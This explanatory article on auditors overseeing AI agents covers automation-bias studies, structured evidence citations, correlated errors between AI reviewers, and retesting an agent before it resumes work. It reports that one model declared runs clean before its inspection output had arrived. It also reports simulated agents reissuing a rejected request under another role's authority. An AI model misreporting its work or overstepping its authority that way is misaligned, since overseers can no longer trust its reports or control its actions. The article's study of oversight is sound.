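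NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes an experiment that comes fairly close to the situation of an auditor who uses an agent. Each of 173 audit practitioners read a scenario in which a data-analysis test showed a possible sign of fraud in a company's sales. When the scenario described the test as the participant's own work, 54% said more work was needed and went to their boss or the company's management. When someone else had developed the test, only 26% did. With a memo about how that person had developed it, the figure was 34%. If the three groups were about equal in size, that is only about five more people, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the memo made a difference.

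An auditor will usually inherit an agent from the firm's technology team, so the lower figures are more relevant. The result is also a reason for the auditor to rewrite the test criteria personally, since people seem to follow up more on a test they helped make.

Auditors' opinions of a tool can also affect their judgment. In Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, 84 auditors assessed a company's valuation of a business unit from papers with planted errors. Some were told that the partner thought earlier audits had been too sceptical. Those auditors gave more weight to evidence for the partner's preferred conclusion if they believed their analytics tool was unusually sophisticated, but not if they believed it was less sophisticated. According to Gies Business' *Study* (2025), auditors also rely more on learning algorithms when a task is hard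 to predict, as testing an unfamiliar control often is.

Some auditors make the opposite mistake. In two experiments, *Coping with changing skill requirements* (2025) found that auditors who felt weak in digital skills discounted a specialist's advice more when the specialist relied heavily on AI. Such an auditor might dismiss all 25 exceptions because an AI agent reported them.

Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists got 19.8% of their ratings right when the suggestion was wrong and 79.7% otherwise. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%.

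The direction of an agent's error may also matter. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with each answer marked right or wrong and a plainly incorrect score of 5 out of 10. When the work deserved 8, the teachers' own scores were 22% further from the fair score if the 5 was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human colleague. When the work deserved 2, the label made no clear difference. If auditors behave similarly, they will defer more to an agent's false exceptions than to its false passes, which is the less serious mistake. But the teachers had everything they needed to find the right score, whereas a workpaper with a false pass often lacks the record that would expose it.

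Finding that record takes effort, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

Auditors reviewing an agent may do better than the radiologists did. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several studies with strong automation bias used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker bias, or none. But none of these experiments asked auditors to review an AI agent's work on an unfamiliar control. Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments on a related question in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*

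One low-effort safeguard is for the auditor to judge a few changes before seeing the agent's answers. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that people may do compulsory checks without thinking, or become more attached to a mistaken first view. Explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone.

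### Citations that a reviewer can follow

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested one way to make checking easier. They simulated office work shared among several AI agents. In one simulation, each service agent paid a customer a credit within its own limit, but the credits together exceeded the company's limit. An auditing agent then inspected the records of 100 runs, 44 of which contained the failure the researchers were looking for.

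When given a short instruction to report in free text, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 87 findings, and a program could match all the evidence to recorded steps for only 42 of them (48.3%). The researchers then required the model to write a structured report stating where each failure arose, how it spread and what harm it did, and citing numbered steps with exact quotations. The model produced 81 findings this time, and the program could match all the evidence for 80 of them (98.8%). The structured version also gave the agent extra tools and checked its report before submission, so the format may not account for the whole gain.

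Structured reports hardly changed detection. They caught all 44 failures, and the free-text reports also raised a risk in all 44 runs, although the program recognised only 43 because one report used an unusual heading. The benefit of the structured reports was that a reviewer could look up the evidence.

A well-formed report can also come from a poor inspection. Grok 4.20 Reasoning followed the required format in 97 of 100 reports but caught only 18 of the 44 failures. According to its logs, it declared runs clean before the output of its inspection commands had arrived.

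A resolvable citation leads to a real record that contains the quoted words, but that record may not support the conclusion. Suppose the agent marks the software company's control as passing and cites two reviews for each of 25 changes, plus the repository's settings page. Every link works, but the settings page shows the rule on only one day in December, and none of the reviews shows what went through the bypass. For this reason, Ma and colleagues also check whether the cited steps establish the violation, and they treat an unproven finding as a lead. For each citation, an auditor can ask whether the conclusion could be false even if the record is accurate.

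A genuine record may also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, recommend stating with every important record whether the retrieval finished, what population the record came from and what it excludes. They cite measurements of 3,413 web addresses in which the readings for 74 stopped at exactly the tool's size limit. Those readings were authentic but may have covered only part of the page. An auditor should likewise suspect that an export of exactly 100 changes might have been cut off by a limit.

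### A second AI reviewer

A firm could have another agent review the first. This is worth doing for ordinary errors, since the best reviewer in FinancialAuditBench more than doubled the share of workpapers that passed. It helps much less when both agents miss the same things. If the first agent misses a problem with probability p_A, the reviewer misses it with probability p_B, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

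P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)).

Suppose the agent and the reviewer each miss 20% of problems. If their misses are independent, 4% of problems get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, about 10% do. With a correlation of 1, the figure is 20%, and the reviewer catches nothing the agent missed.

The figure of 0.39 is the average that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found among nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, for example whether one contradicted the other. By the formula used earlier for controls at the same client, the nine models were worth

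9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The correct answers in this test were the majority views of 100 people on sentences that are often ambiguous, so the figures may be different for audit facts.

Better models do not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common.

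A model's confidence doesn't reveal these shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the errors about which the decision model Jev was most confident. Language models gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same suppliers also made these errors.

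Choosing a reviewer from another model family helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), AI judges checked product data, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that models from four families favoured output from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. All these studies concern tasks other than auditing, but they indicate that changing supplier removes only part of the problem.

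The firm can also change what the reviewer sees. A finished workpaper showing two reviews for each of 25 changes gives an agent little reason to ask about a bypass. The agent is more likely to ask if it starts from the release log and the question "How could a change go live without two reviews?" The firm might also hide who drafted the original conclusion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that an imaging agent's response to false findings depended on their stated source.

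A person should reperform the part of the test that decides the conclusion. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a person shares no AI components with the agent, although people and models may still find the same cases difficult.

### Letting the agent resume

The auditor can return some of the work to the agent sooner than the rest. At the software company, the agent could go back to comparing authors, reviewers and dates for the 1,194 ordinary changes while a person continues to judge the bypasses. Before that, the agent should apply the new criteria to changes that the auditor has already judged but did not use to write the agent's new instructions. If it makes no errors on 25 of them, its error rate could still be as high as about 11%. That result may be enough for the agent to resume work at this client under review, but not to approve it for every company with a repository.

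The test should check for new faults as well as the old one. After Ma and colleagues repaired their simulated workflows, they ran 20 new cases of each of five types. The original failure recurred in only three of the 100 cases, but the auditing agent reported 30 other findings. In one workflow, the repair enforced the limit on customer credits, but agents then reissued a request under another role's authority after finance had rejected it. Similarly, an audit agent newly instructed to accept emergency bypasses might accept all of them, so the test needs at least one bypass that the agent should reject.

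The records from this episode can become a test case for future agents, if the auditor keeps the right ones.

| What to keep | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The agent's original plan, draft and activity log | Showing the error that the test has to catch |
| Model version, instructions, tools and reasoning effort | Repeating the run under the same conditions |
| Every record the agent received, with dates and known gaps | Building the case folder |
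| The auditor's criteria, evidence and conclusion | Writing the answer key |
| Each decision the auditor overrode, with the reason | Writing the grading rules |
| The kind of novelty | Finding the case when a similar client appears |

Ren and colleagues list many of the same records for trading agents, and add a rerun on identical inputs to see whether the agent repeats its decision. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision, so a firm can't assume its software already does.

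Once someone has used the case to improve the agent's instructions, rerunning it can show only whether the old error has come back. A fair test of the new instructions needs new versions of the case, including one where the control is sound and one where the decisive evidence is missing. Before the firm takes any version out of the client's audit file, it needs permission to reuse the material or has to rebuild the case with invented records.
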